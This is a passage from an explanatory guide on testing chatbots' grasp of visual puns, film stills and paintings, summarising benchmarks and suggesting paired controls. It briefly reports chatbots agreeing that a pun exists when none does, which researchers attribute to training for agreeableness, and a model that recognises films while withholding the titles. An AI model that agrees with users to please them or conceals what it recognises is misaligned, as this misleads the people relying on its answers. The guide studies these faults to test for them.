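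A tester who made the pun wants to know whether the chatbot noticed it, and the ratio gives a rough answer. If Claude Sonnet 4.5's tendency to say "yes" to controls applies equally to puns, it would have given about 89 percent of its correct answers ($0.866/0.974$) without noticing the pun. One correct "yes" is then almost no evidence that it noticed. For GPT-5.1 when explaining, the figure is about 11 percent, so a single "yes" is fairly good evidence. These rates are averages, though, and a particular pun may be much easier or harder.

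A "no" can be more informative than a "yes". Claude Sonnet 4.5 said "no" to 13.4 percent of the controls but only 2.6 percent of the puns, so a "no" was about five times as likely when there was no pun. After one correct "yes", a tester with time for one more picture should therefore show the chatbot a control instead of another joke.

### Did explaining make the difference?

GPT-5.1's correct rejections rose from 37.9 percent in the yes-or-no task to 91.0 percent in the explaining task. Xu and colleagues suggest that a chatbot becomes more careful when it has to give reasons, but the instructions also changed. The yes-or-no prompt didn't define a pun, while the explaining prompt strictly required the pun word to appear in the caption, have two meanings and link the text to the picture. The naming task came with definitions but not the strict rule, and GPT-5.1 already rejected 76.8 percent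 of the controls there, so much of its improvement came before it had to explain anything. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did slightly worse on the naming task, correctly rejecting 7.2 percent.

In the stricter task, where GPT-5.1 had to explain the puns, its hit rate fell from 93.3 to 79.4 percent, but it was much better at telling puns from other captions. A tester who used only real puns would have seen only the drop and concluded that GPT-5.1 was worse at puns in this task.

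Some of the false alarms in the yes-or-no task are also defensible. When the caption reads "We make a great romantic couple", the picture still shows two pears holding hands, and a person might well think of "pair" and call it a visual pun. MultiPun counts that answer as wrong because the caption doesn't include the word "pear". The main results pool both types of control, so we can't tell how many errors were of this kind. I expect the strict rule to help most with these items.

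A picture of two hugging bananas with the caption "You are my banana mate" is a clearer test. Gemini 3 Pro explained that "banana" sounds like "soul". Claude Sonnet 4.5 read "I'm your biggest lamp in the room" as a pun in which "lamp" stood in for "fan". Both explanations are wrong under any definition of a pun. A hobbyist can easily recognise such mistakes, so it is worth asking for an explanation even when the test is only about whether the chatbot notices the pun.

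Xu and colleagues partly blame the models' training to be agreeable. If they are right, a chatbot may be able to tell that there is no pun and still go along with the question. GPT-5.1's results fit this explanation, because it could reject most controls once it had clear criteria. A tester should use the result with criteria to judge whether the chatbot can tell puns from non-puns, and the yes-or-no result to judge whether it will say so when a user casually asks.

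They also tried a longer prompt that told the model to describe the objects, copy the words actually in the caption, and then check that the two were genuinely connected. With this prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5's correct rejections of sound-alike controls rose from 35.3 to 49.5 percent, and those of Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, an open model, doubled to 77.6 percent. The gains are probably real, but the prompt gave away a few of the answers by warning that "banana" does not sound like "soul" and that "lamp" is not "fan", both of which are mistakes from the test itself.

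The best thing to look for in a written explanation is the alternative word, which in a sound-alike pun is the word that the pun word sounds like. The model can copy the pun word from the caption, but it has to work out the alternative. When Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct recognised such a pun in the explaining task, it gave the right pun word 90.1 percent of the time and the right alternative word only 40.7 percent. For GPT-5.1 the figures were 100 and 89 percent. When a larger Qwen model was shown a picture of a rubbish bin wearing a belt, with the caption "What a waist", it wrote a fluent paragraph about waists, belts and compliments but never mentioned "waste".

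An answer key can miss a good reading, however. In another item, a bowl of soup goes bowling over the caption "Super bowl". According to the key, the joke is about the two meanings of "bowl". Gemini 3 Pro explained it as a "soup-er bowl". The study lists this as an error, but it seems to me at least as good as the key's explanation. The study also found that GPT-5.1's explanations lost to the reference explanations about 90 percent of the time, but for a similar reason this is weak evidence. GPT-4o wrote the reference explanations, and another language model was the judge.

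OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have since replaced the three models in the table, so these rates may no longer apply. A newer model may say "yes" much less often, which a tester can check with a few controls.

### Spoiled puns and edited pictures

A control's difficulty depends on how close it is to the joke. *Pun Unintended*, the text-only study in which "attention" became "ukulele", measured this by spoiling the same puns in four ways. In "Long fairy tales have a tendency to dragon", which puns on "drag on", Zangari and Marcuzzo replaced "dragon" with "wyvern" (close in meaning to the pun word), "prolong" (close in meaning to "drag on"), "brag gone" (nonsense with a similar sound) or "tick" (a random word). They did this to 200 puns and added 100 randomly generated sentences.

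The models rejected at least 80 percent of the random sentences. Alone, that result would have suggested that they had no bias towards finding puns. But on the spoiled puns, GPT-4o, the best model overall, was right about only 33 percent of the sound-alike nonsense and 59 percent of the versions like "prolong". Zangari and Marcuzzo suspect that models repair the pun while reading it. An unrelated holiday photograph would be as easy a control as the random sentences, and a tester who used one would probably overrate the chatbot.

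A model can also do well on a pun test by recognising the formulas that many English puns follow, such as "Old bankers never die, they just lose interest". In the older test set that the study used, 171 of the 173 sentences with one of six such patterns were puns. Zangari and Marcuzzo then built a set in which half of the sentences with these patterns were not puns. GPT-4o's precision, the share of its "pun" answers that were correct, was 97.9 percent on the older set and 79.7 percent on the new one.

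Five native English speakers also examined 80 wrong answers from each of three models. Of GPT-4o's 80, 66 relied on a second meaning that the sentence didn't support, and 50 paired words that weren't similar enough for a pun. Claiming that "banana" sounds like "soul" is the same kind of mistake, made about a picture. The models in *Pun Unintended* are older than the newest ones in MultiPun, so the two studies suggest that the problem lasted through at least one generation of models.

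*HumorDB* (Jain, Feitosa and Kreiman, 2024) is the closest equivalent for pictures without captions. It contains 1,271 pairs, each made up of a funny picture and a version edited to remove the funny part. One original shows surgeons who seem to have removed a mobile phone from a patient's hand, and 83.3 percent of raters found it funny. With the phone gone, 85.7 percent said the picture was not funny.

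Jain and colleagues asked vision-language models both "Is the image funny?" and "Is the image not funny?" and averaged the results. When they left out the edited pictures, which served as controls, GPT-4o did about 10 percent better. They think it had probably seen the originals on the internet. That is possible, but most of the remaining pictures were funny, so a model that tended to call pictures funny would also have done better.

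A chatbot that explains jokes well may still invent an explanation where there is no joke. Human raters gave GPT-4o's explanations an average of 3.9 out of 5 for identifying what was funny. However, it called both a cartoon of an operation and an edited version of it funny, while 83 percent of people found the original funny and only 14 percent the edited version. GPT-4o said that the surgeons in the original were treating the patient like food, and that in the edited version a surgeon was throwing organs like a basketball while a colleague waited with a plate.

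People rated the original picture funnier than the edited one in 86.4 percent of the pairs, so in roughly one pair in seven the edit didn't make the picture less funny. A tester who makes controls by removing the obvious joke shouldn't assume that no humor is left.

### New Yorker captions and other benchmarks

The cartoon caption tasks that CORDIS described use a different control. *Do Androids Laugh at Electric Sheep?* (Hessel, Marasović and colleagues, 2022) includes a matching task in which a model gets a New Yorker cartoon and five captions, only one of which belongs to it. The other four were finalists for other cartoons, so they are good jokes that don't fit this one. A language model that saw only the captions got 19.4 percent right, about the 20 percent expected from guessing. The best model given the images reached 62 percent, and people reached 94 percent.

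The ranking task, choosing the better of two captions for the same cartoon, depended much less on the cartoon. The caption-only model agreed with the magazine's editors 64.5 percent of the time, and people did so 64.6 percent of the time. In the explaining task, judges preferred a human explanation to GPT-4's in more than two thirds of cases, even though GPT-4 worked from human-written descriptions of the cartoons and did not have to interpret the drawings.

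These results are now out of date. *Learning to Think Like a Cartoon Captionist* (Vural, Kukul and colleagues, 2026) repeated the matching task with newer models, and OpenAI's o3 got 83.3 percent. A professional caption writer got everything right, while 21 people without that experience averaged 53 percent. The earlier figure of 94 percent came from three people, two of whom were on the research team. Whether o3 had reached human level on this test therefore depends on which people it is compared with.

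Contamination is also hard to rule out, because the contest has been public for years. Vural and colleagues note that OpenAI has an agreement to display New Yorker material in its products, but that the agreement doesn't mean OpenAI trained on the captions.

In July 2026, Liang and colleagues ran a wider comparison of GPT-4o and ten open-weight models (which anyone can download) on seven benchmarks. They took the human scores from the original papers. Five of the twelve tasks involve reading manga, such as counting the characters in a panel. The table shows accuracy in percent for the other seven tasks.

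| Task | GPT-4o | Best open-weight model | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say who is hero, villain or victim in a meme (ExHVV) | 74.8 | 80.0 | 81.0 |
| Detect dark humour (DarkHumor) | 61.5 | 66.4 | not given |
| Say whether a picture is funny (HumorDB) | 60.0 | 74.7 | 85.0 |
| Choose the moral of a comic (YesBut-v2) | 80.4 | 84.7 | 91.3 |
| Choose the title of a comic (YesBut-v2) | 80.6 | 83.3 | 97.5 |
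| Match a caption to a New Yorker cartoon | 82.3 | 61.8 | 94.0 |
| Fill a gap in a question about a meme (MemeQA) | 59.6 | 60.4 | 81.9 |

GPT-4o is by far the best model on New Yorker captions, but on HumorDB it scores only ten points above guessing. A tester who used only captions would have greatly overestimated how well it recognises jokes. The comparison includes no newer commercial models, so it can't show how much closer current ones come to human performance.

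Liang and colleagues conclude that interpreting humour is harder for models than recognising it. The table only partly supports this. The gap between the best model and people is larger on HumorDB, a recognition task, than on choosing the moral of a comic, which Liang and colleagues count as interpretation. The interpretation tasks are also multiple choice, and picking the right moral from a list is easier than explaining a joke from scratch.

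A few scores in the full results look like the result of technical faults. Gemma-4-31B, a fairly large model, located manga panels correctly only 10 percent of the time, while a much smaller Qwen model scored 79 percent. The most likely cause is that the scoring software couldn't read some of Gemma's answers.

### Making a pair at home

A tester can avoid most of these problems with a few home-made puns, each with its own control. A good first choice is a same-spelling pun whose caption sounds ordinary. For example, the caption could be "The letter arrived with its seal broken", and the picture could show a postman delivering an envelope together with a seal whose flipper is in plaster. The pun is on "seal", with the animal as the literal sense and the wax on an envelope as the figurative one. If the tester writes down the word and both senses before questioning the chatbot, these notes can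 be used to check the answer and form the start of a rubric.

For the control, the tester can replace the seal with a penguin and keep everything else the same, including the caption and the plaster. This removes the pun but leaves the picture just as silly. A chatbot that responds to silliness or reads only the caption will probably still report a pun, and may even describe the penguin as a seal. Both kinds of control in MultiPun change the caption instead, so a model could in principle reject many of them without looking at the picture.

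The joke should be the tester's own or very recent. A recent joke is riskier because puns circulate in many versions, as Zangari and Marcuzzo point out, and a new cartoon may reuse an old line. Searching the web for the caption takes a minute and will catch obvious reuse. The seal joke above, like Friedel's tennis court, is now useful only as a pattern for new tests.

If the tester edits the picture, they should run both halves through the same software. Jain and colleagues retouched the funny and the unfunny versions alike, so that a model couldn't use traces of editing to tell them apart. The tester can also show the halves to a few people who don't know about the test, with each person seeing only one. If they find a joke in the penguin, or miss the one in the seal, the pair needs more work.

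The tester then gives each half to the chatbot in a fresh conversation, with exactly the same question. The question should be neutral, unlike OpenAI's "What is funny about this image?" One example is "Is there a joke in this picture and its caption, or not? If there is, explain how it works." This wording lets the chatbot answer "no", and the explanation lets the tester check whether it found both meanings of "seal".

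The simplest way to score the answers is to count a pair as passed only if the chatbot explains the joke and finds none in the control. In a yes-or-no task, a program that always says "yes" then passes no pairs, and one that guesses at random passes about a quarter. If the two answers were independent, Claude Sonnet 4.5's rates in MultiPun's yes-or-no task would give a pass rate of about 13 percent ($0.974 \times 0.134$), which is below chance, and GPT-5.1's rates in the explaining task would give about 72 percent.

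The tester can also work out a likelihood ratio from the same answers. Nine correct "yes" answers to ten jokes and three false alarms on ten controls give $0.9/0.3 = 3$. With no false alarms, the formula divides by zero, but the chatbot may still invent jokes sometimes. A chatbot that does so on one control in four would still have no false alarms on ten controls about 6 percent of the time.

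## Testing with film stills

A tester can ask a chatbot several kinds of question about a film still, whereas a visual joke has only one thing to explain. Some of the answers are much easier to check than others. For example, a still might show a man in a suit sitting alone at a table with two plates, at the left edge of the picture, with only an empty room in the right half.

| What the question is about | Example | How to check the answer |
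|---|---|---|
| Visible content | How many plates are on the table? | Look at the picture |
| Shot size and camera angle | How much of the man is in the frame, and is the camera above or below his eyes? | Look at the picture, with a definition of each term at hand |
| Story | What has probably just happened? | Watch the scene |
| Reason for the framing | Why did the director leave half of the picture empty? | Ask the director, or compare the answer with informed readings |

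The questions lower in the table are more interesting, but a generic answer to them can more easily pass for a good one. "The empty space conveys his loneliness" sounds perceptive, yet it would fit almost any picture of one person in a large room. A tester who asks all four questions can at least notice when a chatbot gives a fluent interpretation but miscounts the plates.

A single frame can't test whether a chatbot understands movement, sound or editing. Telling whether the camera moved towards a man at a table or zoomed in on him takes at least two frames, because the main difference is how the table and the wall behind it shift relative to each other. A still also has no dialogue or music, and it doesn't show the previous shot. If a chatbot mentions a slow camera movement or a tense score, it has either made this up or remembered it from the film.

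### When the chatbot knows the film

ChatGPT could have answered the Noevers' question about *Raiders of the Lost Ark* just by recognising the film. Recognising the film can also be enough to answer a question about framing, because critics have written at length about famous shots. The chatbot can repeat their analysis, and its answer will seem to come from examining the still closely.

In *DIS-CO*, Duarte, Zhao and colleagues (2025) measured how often models recognise a film from a frame. They wanted to find out whether companies had trained models on copyrighted films, but their results are also useful for choosing a still. They collected 14,000 frames from 100 films. Half the films were hits from 2022 or earlier, and half came out after October 2023, when the models' training data ended. Each film supplied 100 main frames, which usually show important characters, and 40 neutral frames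 of landscapes, objects or minor characters.

The models had to name the film without a list of titles to choose from. As a control, a small model, Qwen2-VL 7B, wrote a paragraph describing each frame without revealing the film, and the models tried to name the film from that description alone. The table shows GPT-4o's success rates in percent.

| Frames | From the picture | From the description | From the picture only |
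|---|---|---|---|
| Older films, main | 70.4 | 19.7 | 51.2 |
| Older films, neutral | 33.8 | 12.8 | 22.6 |
| Newer films, main | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| Newer films, neutral | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

GPT-4o named *Frozen* nearly 90 percent of the time and *Aquaman and the Lost Kingdom*, from December 2023, less than 2 percent of the time. More surprisingly, it named the film for 34 percent of the neutral frames from older films, though these frames show little that is specific to the film. For about a third of the frames it got right, the description alone was enough. A longer description might have been enough for more, so the last column probably overstates how much GPT-4o relied on having seen the images before.

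Ten people tried the same task on 200 of the pictures. On neutral frames, they were right 19.0 percent of the time for films they had seen and 2.3 percent for films they hadn't. Duarte and colleagues compare the 19.0 percent with GPT-4o's 22.6 percent, but GPT-4o's 33.8 percent is a fairer comparison because they did not remove the frames that people could have identified from a description. By that measure, GPT-4o was considerably better at recognising unremarkable frames than people who had watched the films, although ten people is a small group. The low score for unseen films also suggests that GPT-4o was not just working out the titles from general knowledge. It may have learned the images from trailers or published stills instead of whole films, but this poses the same problem for a tester.

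GPT-4o had pre-release information about 20 of the 50 newer films and could describe the plans for the *Aquaman* sequel in some detail, but it identified at most 6 percent of the frames from any of the 20. A new film is therefore a fairly safe choice even if the chatbot was trained on text about its production. Recognition was better for higher-grossing films, so the famous shots testers like to use are probably among the worst choices.

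GPT-4o is now an old model, but newer ones have also learned a lot about films. Bamman, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Multimodal Narrative Understanding of Popular Hollywood Films*, wrote 779 multiple-choice questions about 61 popular films from 1929 to 1963. Given only a film's title and year, Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 39.4 percent correctly, Claude Opus 4.7 40.7 percent and GPT-5.5 38.8 percent, compared with 25 percent for guessing. They also report a similar result from Zaranis, Farinhas and colleagues (2025), in *How Well Do Vision-Language Models Understand Movies?*, where Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 66.3 percent from the title and date alone, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Some of this advantage may come from ruling out unlikely options rather than from memory.

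Bamman and colleagues discarded the 151 questions that the three models found easiest, which lowered the models' average score to 25 percent. This removed 39 percent of the questions about representation (such as whether a film has two named women who talk about something other than a man) and 24 percent of those about symbolism, but only 13 percent of those about settings. The first two groups are small, with 36 and 29 questions, but the pattern makes sense if the models were trained on film criticism. Questions about meaning may be the easiest to answer without seeing the picture, even though they look like the most demanding test of a chatbot's ability to interpret it.

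Recognising these older films from frames was harder. Given five frames at a time, Gemini 3 Flash named the film in 28.4 percent of attempts, GPT-5-mini in 3.3 percent and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 2.1 percent. On the remaining 628 questions, the models did no better on the films they named more often. That suggests the filtering worked, but recognition could still distort the results of a home-made test, where nobody has removed the questions that can be answered from the title.

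### Naming the shot

Questions about shot size and camera angle largely avoid this problem, because critics rarely record these details for an ordinary frame. But the terms are less exact than they sound. *AesRM* (2026), a paper on video aesthetics, defines a medium close-up as showing a person "roughly up to the chest" and a close-up as showing one "from the chest up", so the same picture could fit either definition.

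The list also explains shot size by the distance between camera and subject. *Measuring the evolution of camera distance across a century of film* (2026) distinguishes shot size from camera distance. A full shot of a man and a full shot of a penguin both show the whole body, but the camera is not at the same distance from each. Wide-angle and telephoto lenses make the distance even harder to judge. A tester should therefore ask how much of the subject is in the frame, not how far away the camera was.

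The main test of this vocabulary in 2025 was *ShotBench* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2025). It has 3,572 multiple-choice questions on images and short clips from more than 200 films, mostly Oscar nominees for cinematography. The image labels came from ShotDeck, a professional reference site, and annotators checked them. GPT-4o scored highest of the 24 models tested, at 59.3 percent, and about half the models scored below 50 percent. GPT-4o got 69.3 percent on shot size, 58.2 on camera angle and 48.3 on camera movement.

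When GPT-4o got the shot size wrong, it usually chose a neighbouring category. It labelled 36.2 percent of medium shots, which show a person from the waist up, as medium close-ups. That is a much smaller mistake than calling a wide landscape a close-up, so a tester may want to record the two kinds of error separately.

Some of the questions were also faulty. In *RefineShot*, Wu, Cai and colleagues (2025) point out that the lighting questions mixed terms for direction, contrast and hardness. A picture can have side light, high contrast and hard light all at once, so more than one option could be right. They revised 961 questions to make the options mutually exclusive.

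They also compared the models' reasons with their answers. ShotVL-3B, a small model that the ShotBench team had trained on film questions, lost 8.9 points when answers that contradicted its reasoning were counted as wrong. Two general-purpose Qwen models lost less than one point. The exact figures are uncertain because another language model judged the contradictions. Still, a tester who asks for a reason should check that it supports the answer.

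One study suggests that models are better at recognising how a shot looks than at naming the technique behind it. *CinematicVQA* (Xing, Verlani and colleagues, 2026) used comments by film experts to build 4,596 test questions about video clips. The questions ask about the technique, its visual effect, its role in the story, or the connection between them. The best model, InternVL-3.5-8B, scored 47 percent. Qwen3-VL-8B chose the right description of how the composition looked 60 percent of the time, but the right name for the technique only 29 percent. However, the wrong options for the naming questions may simply have been more tempting, since language models helped to write them.

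In *Seeking Universal Shot Language Understanding Solutions*, Liu, Kamarthi and colleagues (2026) trained different parts of Qwen3-VL-8B on film questions. Before this training, the model averaged 37.7 percent across five areas, such as lighting and composition. Training only the image encoder raised the average to 47.1 percent, and training only the language model raised it to 56.3 percent.

The comparison favours the language model, which had nearly six times as many adjustable parameters as the encoder. However, training only the small component that connects the encoder to the language model gave 50.8 percent, even though that component has far fewer parameters than the encoder. The encoder had probably already picked up most of what the questions required, and the model needed to learn which words went with it. Versions trained on all the film data beat Gemini 3.0 Pro by 22 percent in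 relative accuracy on film tasks they had not been trained on.

The simplest way to tell whether a chatbot has misread a film still or misused a technical term is to ask about the framing in both plain and technical words. If it correctly says that the picture cuts the man off at the waist but calls this a close-up, it has understood the framing but misused the term. Defining the terms in advance makes the technical question fairer.

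Asking for step-by-step reasoning is a less reliable remedy. It changed Qwen3-VL-8B's choice on about a third of the questions in CinematicVQA, but the model lost 472 correct answers and gained 460. Xing and colleagues found that when reasoning turned a right answer into a wrong one, models tended to describe the clip first and then choose the option closest to their own wording.

### The story and the director's reasons

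Stills are a poor basis for questions about a whole story. Gemini 3 Flash answered 61.1 percent of the 628 Hollywood questions correctly with the complete film, including sound, 48.1 percent with only the dialogue, 39.3 percent with only 256 silent frames from across the film, and 26.6 percent with neither frames nor dialogue. People who watched ten of the films, and could go back to check, answered 82 percent of the questions about those films correctly.

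Asking about the moment in the frame is fairer than asking about the whole plot. Even then, a wrong guess about what has just happened is weak evidence against a chatbot, because a person who hasn't seen the film might guess wrong too. For example, a man sitting at a table could be waiting for his wife or mourning her. It is reasonable to pass an answer if it fits everything visible and identifies the details it relies on.

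*TAKE 85* (Shinozaki-Conefrey, Pascaud and colleagues, 2026) studied the most open kind of question, why a director made a particular choice. The researchers asked the same 12 questions about each of 398 short films, three on the overall intention and nine on details such as lighting, composition and music. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the reference answers from frames, subtitles, descriptions of the pictures and sound, and notes on the film's intentions. Film experts checked the answers for 87 films and marked only three of 1,044 as wrong. The paper attributes the notes both to the directors and to the YouTube channel that distributes the films, so they may not be the directors' own accounts.

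The models received everything except the notes. Gemini 3.5 Flash was the best of ten, with 58.1 out of 100 on the nine detailed questions, and Qwen3.5-27B came next with 45.9. For these scores, a judge model rated how closely each answer matched the reference. When the judge instead counted how many of the reference's separate claims an answer contained, Gemini 3.5 Flash scored only 18.1. A shot can have several valid readings, so an answer can give a good reason for a choice and still leave out most of those claims. The ranking is therefore more informative than the scores.

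The most useful part for testing with stills is an experiment in which Shinozaki-Conefrey and colleagues removed some of the inputs to one model, Gemma 4 26B. In the table, "captions" are written descriptions of the shots, "sound" is a written description of the music and sound effects, and scores are out of 100.

| Input | Lighting, colour and composition | Music, sound and dialogue | All nine questions |
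|---|---|---|---|
| 20 frames | 22.1 | 2.7 | 16.3 |
| Frames and subtitles | 33.0 | 18.1 | 31.4 |
| Frames, captions and subtitles | 41.4 | 17.3 | 34.4 |
| Subtitles and sound | 0.0 | 38.1 | 23.9 |
| Captions, subtitles and sound | 28.8 | 39.3 | 37.4 |
| Everything | 38.0 | 37.6 | 39.5 |

Without frames or captions, Gemma scored zero on the visual questions, as it should. Removing the sound description lowered its score on the audio questions by more than half but slightly raised its score on the visual ones.

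Adding subtitles to the frames raised the score for lighting, colour and composition from 22.1 to 33.0, although dialogue rarely mentions any of these. This is probably because knowing what happens in a room makes it easier to explain why the room is blue. Someone who provides only a still and asks why the director framed the shot that way is therefore also asking the chatbot to guess the story. Adding two sentences of plot would make the question fairer, as long as they don't contain the answer.

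Removing the frames but keeping the captions lowered the overall score by only about two points, but the visual score by nine. A written description can evidently replace much of what a model gets from a picture. A good interpretation of a still may therefore depend on which things are in it and hardly at all on how the director arranged them.

These results are more useful for seeing where models go wrong than for judging how good the best ones are now. CinematicVQA and TAKE 85 tested mostly open models, many of them small, and a current commercial chatbot may do considerably better.

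### Choosing a still and checking the answer

The safest still comes from the tester's own footage, which should stay offline. A phone and a willing friend are enough to film a man sitting at a table with half of the picture empty. Because the tester directed the scene, they know why that half is empty. The reason might be that the man's wife used to sit there. The tester should write this down before asking the chatbot, while accepting that it could give another good reason.

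Filming the scene oneself also makes it easy to create a minimal pair. In the second version, the man sits in the same place, but the camera moves to put him in the middle of the frame. If the chatbot again mentions empty space to one side of him, it is describing what film stills are often like rather than what this one shows.

The next best choice is a film that came out after the chatbot's training cutoff, a date that companies often publish. The tester should take a frame from the film itself and avoid posters and trailers, because these may have appeared before the cutoff. The tester should also turn off web search, or the chatbot may find reviews of the film.

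Whatever the still's source, the tester should show it to the chatbot in a separate conversation and ask for the film's name. Asking in the test conversation could prompt the chatbot to come up with a title and use it in later answers. The question should be open-ended, without a list of possible titles. When GPT-4o chose from four titles, it picked the right one for 41 percent of the neutral frames from newer films, although it could almost never name those films unaided. If the chatbot names the film correctly, the tester should use another still.

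A chatbot that doesn't name a film may still recognise it. Duarte and colleagues trained a small model to answer "Copyrighted Content" instead of *Moana* for frames from that film. The model then gave the same answer for 62.5 percent of the neutral frames from *The Lion King*, which had not been part of this training. A commercial chatbot might likewise withhold a title that it recognises. If its answer includes characters' names or describes events that aren't in the frame, that is a sign that it recognises the film.

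A tester who uses a still from a famous film can also ask the same question without the still, giving only the title and a short reference to the scene. Details that appear in both answers should not count in the chatbot's favor. This is stricter than necessary, because the chatbot may have gotten some of those details from the still too, but the remaining details are more likely to come from the image.

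The last check is to replace the picture with a written description. The tester describes the people, objects and setting, leaves out the title and the feature under test, and asks the same question in a new conversation. For the man at the table, the description might read:

> A film still shows a man in a suit sitting alone at a dining table. There are two plates on the table, and only his has food. The room is tidy and the curtains are closed.

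This leaves out his position and the empty half of the room. If the chatbot gives much the same interpretation as it did for the picture, it could have reached it without noticing the framing. If only its answer to the picture connects the empty space with the missing person, it probably used the framing.

If the chatbot answers poorly about the picture, the tester can add the framing to the description and ask again. A good answer then suggests that the chatbot can interpret the framing but didn't notice it in the picture. If the answer is still poor, noticing the framing probably wouldn't have helped.

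## Testing with paintings and abstract art

Suppose a tester shows a chatbot a little-known abstract painting, a grey canvas with a narrow red band near the upper edge, and asks what it expresses. The chatbot answers that the painting conveys tension beneath a calm surface. This answer would suit hundreds of other paintings, but it is hard to fault because the painting has hardly any objects to misname and nobody can point to the correct reading. With a visual pun, the tester could check whether the answer included the pun word, and with a still from a home-made film, the director would know why half the frame was empty.

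Zhao, Guilbeault and Goldberg (2026), in *Free-form Association Tasks Reveal Stereotype Hallucination in Large Language Models*, showed each of 300 people four pictures from a set of eight abstract artworks and four inkblots. For every picture, each person named three objects, three concepts and a feeling. The answers varied a great deal and gave almost no clue to whether a person was, for example, a Republican or a Democrat.

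GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.2, two small and now dated models, gave much more uniform answers than people did, even at settings that made their word choice more random. A critic who had to interpret one painting 80 times would repeat herself too, so this isn't necessarily a fault. To make the comparison fairer, Zhao and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini each person's answers to three pictures and had it predict that person's answers to a fourth. Its predictions for different people still resembled each other more than the people's actual answers did. A tester has more reason to worry if a chatbot gives much the same reading of different paintings.

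### What a tester can check

Some claims about a painting are as easy to check as the number of plates in a film still. The table sorts a few claims a chatbot might make about the grey canvas.

| Claim | Can the tester check it? |
|---|---|
| A red band runs near the upper edge | Yes, by looking |
| The paint is acrylic | Yes, from the museum's label, though often not from a photograph |
| The painter is Mark Rothko | Yes, from a catalogue |
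| The mood is hopeful | Only whether the chatbot agrees with itself in another conversation |
| The red band stands for danger | No, but the tester can ask for reasons and check that the painting has the features they mention |

*Abstract4D* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes more than 120,000 abstract paintings by form, colour, texture and composition. These four headings are useful for the claims that only require looking. A tester could note in advance that the grey painting has straight edges, mostly cool colours, a smooth surface and its one accent at the top.

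Testers need a reference book to check a chatbot's claims about a painting's history, because its date and circumstances are rarely visible in it. In *MMArt*, Wang, Ding and colleagues (2026) collected narrative, formal, emotional and historical descriptions of 74,234 paintings and found that the historical ones were the hardest to replace with the others.

It makes sense to check the facts before judging the interpretation. *CArtBench* (2026), a benchmark of Chinese art, did this with four models' new interpretations of 25 famous works. Three specialists rejected any answer that seriously misread the work or invented facts, then rated the rest from 1 to 5. Depending on the model, 71 to 88 percent of answers passed the first step. The models' average ratings for those answers differed much less, from 3.57 to 3.75 on the main criteria. The specialists most often rejected answers for giving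 the wrong dynasty or misreading the content. Twenty-five works are too few to rank the models, but the result suggests that a tester may learn more from a chatbot's factual mistakes than from how polished its interpretations are.

The boundary between fact and argument isn't always clear, even to experts. Yu, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Cultural Expert-Level Art Critique Evaluation with Vision-Language Models*, drew on the art historian Erwin Panofsky to divide the understanding of art into five levels: what is visible, technique, symbolism, historical context and philosophical meaning. Fifteen models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, wrote critiques that did better on the first two levels than on the other three. Claude Opus 4.5 was also the judge, though it had an expert's critique of each work for comparison. When human experts scored critiques, they agreed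 less about accuracy and cultural interpretation (0.35, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect) than about coverage and writing quality (0.54). The low agreement on accuracy suggests that some of the "facts" were open to dispute.

### The Stuttgart study

The most detailed study of how models interpret the mood of artworks is *Artwork Interpretation with Vision Language Models* (Padó and Thomas, 2025), by a computational linguist and an art historian at the University of Stuttgart. They chose 38 works from a large image archive, mostly paintings, with some sculptures, drawings and photographs. They picked the works in pairs of similar images, such as two circus scenes by Georges Seurat, to test how stable the interpretations were. They gave the models no titles and masked writing in a few images.

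They put eight questions to three fairly small open-weight models, LLaVA-Llama-8B and two versions of Qwen with 7 and 32 billion parameters. The questions asked:

1. what kind of artwork it was
2. what it showed
3. whether it involved an emotion
4. whether the emotion was positive or negative
5. which emotion it was
6. how the artist expressed it
7. whether the work used a symbol for it
8. how intense it was

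The paper reports 960 answers from 20 pairs, but it lists only 19 pairs of works, which makes 912 answers ($38 \times 8 \times 3$). Padó and Thomas graded the answers themselves and described their consensus in words, without scores.

The models almost always identified the type of artwork and mostly described its content correctly. They also explained fairly well how the artist expressed the emotion. One of the Qwen models described how a mountain landscape by Caspar David Friedrich shades from warm yellow to cooler blue, and connected its emptiness with loneliness. Padó and Thomas thought an art historian would have almost nothing to add.

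The models did worst on symbols. They almost always answered "yes" when asked whether a work used one, and then had to name one. They presented facial expressions, soft colours or the contrast of light and shadow as symbols, though these express a mood directly and do not stand for anything by convention. Only the larger Qwen model sometimes answered that a work used no symbol. LLaVA described a halo on the figure of Melancholy in an engraving by Albrecht Dürer, but the figure has none.

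They also nearly always said "yes" to the question about emotion, but this is harder to interpret. Padó and Thomas had chosen works for their relatively clear emotional content, so "yes" was usually a reasonable answer. As with jokes, a tester needs controls for which the right answer is "no", such as a botanical drawing or a plain geometric pattern.

All three models used "contemplation" for more than half of the images. Padó and Thomas suggest that the word may describe how artworks in general differ from the photographs that probably made up most of the training data. If so, a model could use it correctly just by identifying a picture as an artwork, and the word would be almost no evidence that the model had detected anything specific to that picture.

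The models described contradictory moods in works with few recognisable objects. The paper counts three highly abstract images but names three pairs, by J. M. W. Turner, James McNeill Whistler and Mark Rothko. The models found both positive and negative emotions in these works and added phrases such as "depending on the viewer". That could be a sensible answer to an ambiguous painting. Padó and Thomas treat it as inconsistency, but they asked each question separately, so a model could not see its earlier answers. The Turner and Whistler pictures still show scenes, so the evidence on fully abstract painting comes from the two Rothkos, which account for only 48 of the answers.

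A chatbot's contradictions are easier to judge when a picture has a clear subject. In Camille Corot's *The Blast*, wind bends the trees around a lone walker. The smaller Qwen model described the scene as "a peaceful moment of reflection", then labeled its emotion negative because the storm could evoke fear.

Mistakes are even easier to spot when the tester knows the story behind a painting. Eugène Delacroix painted Medea, who kills her children in Greek myth, holding a dagger. The larger Qwen model described a tender and serene mother and called the emotion positive. A tester who knows the myth can see that this is wrong, but might never notice an equally bad misreading of a Rothko.

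The larger Qwen model also mistook Seurat's *Circus Sideshow* for his better-known *A Sunday Afternoon on the Island of La Grande Jatte*, and mixed details of the two in its description. Famous works can therefore cause mistakes as well as give away answers, as they do with film stills. The paper does not cover the large commercial models of the time, and newer models may do much better. But a tester can look for the same faults in any model, starting with a few pairs of similar paintings.

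### Naming the artist or style

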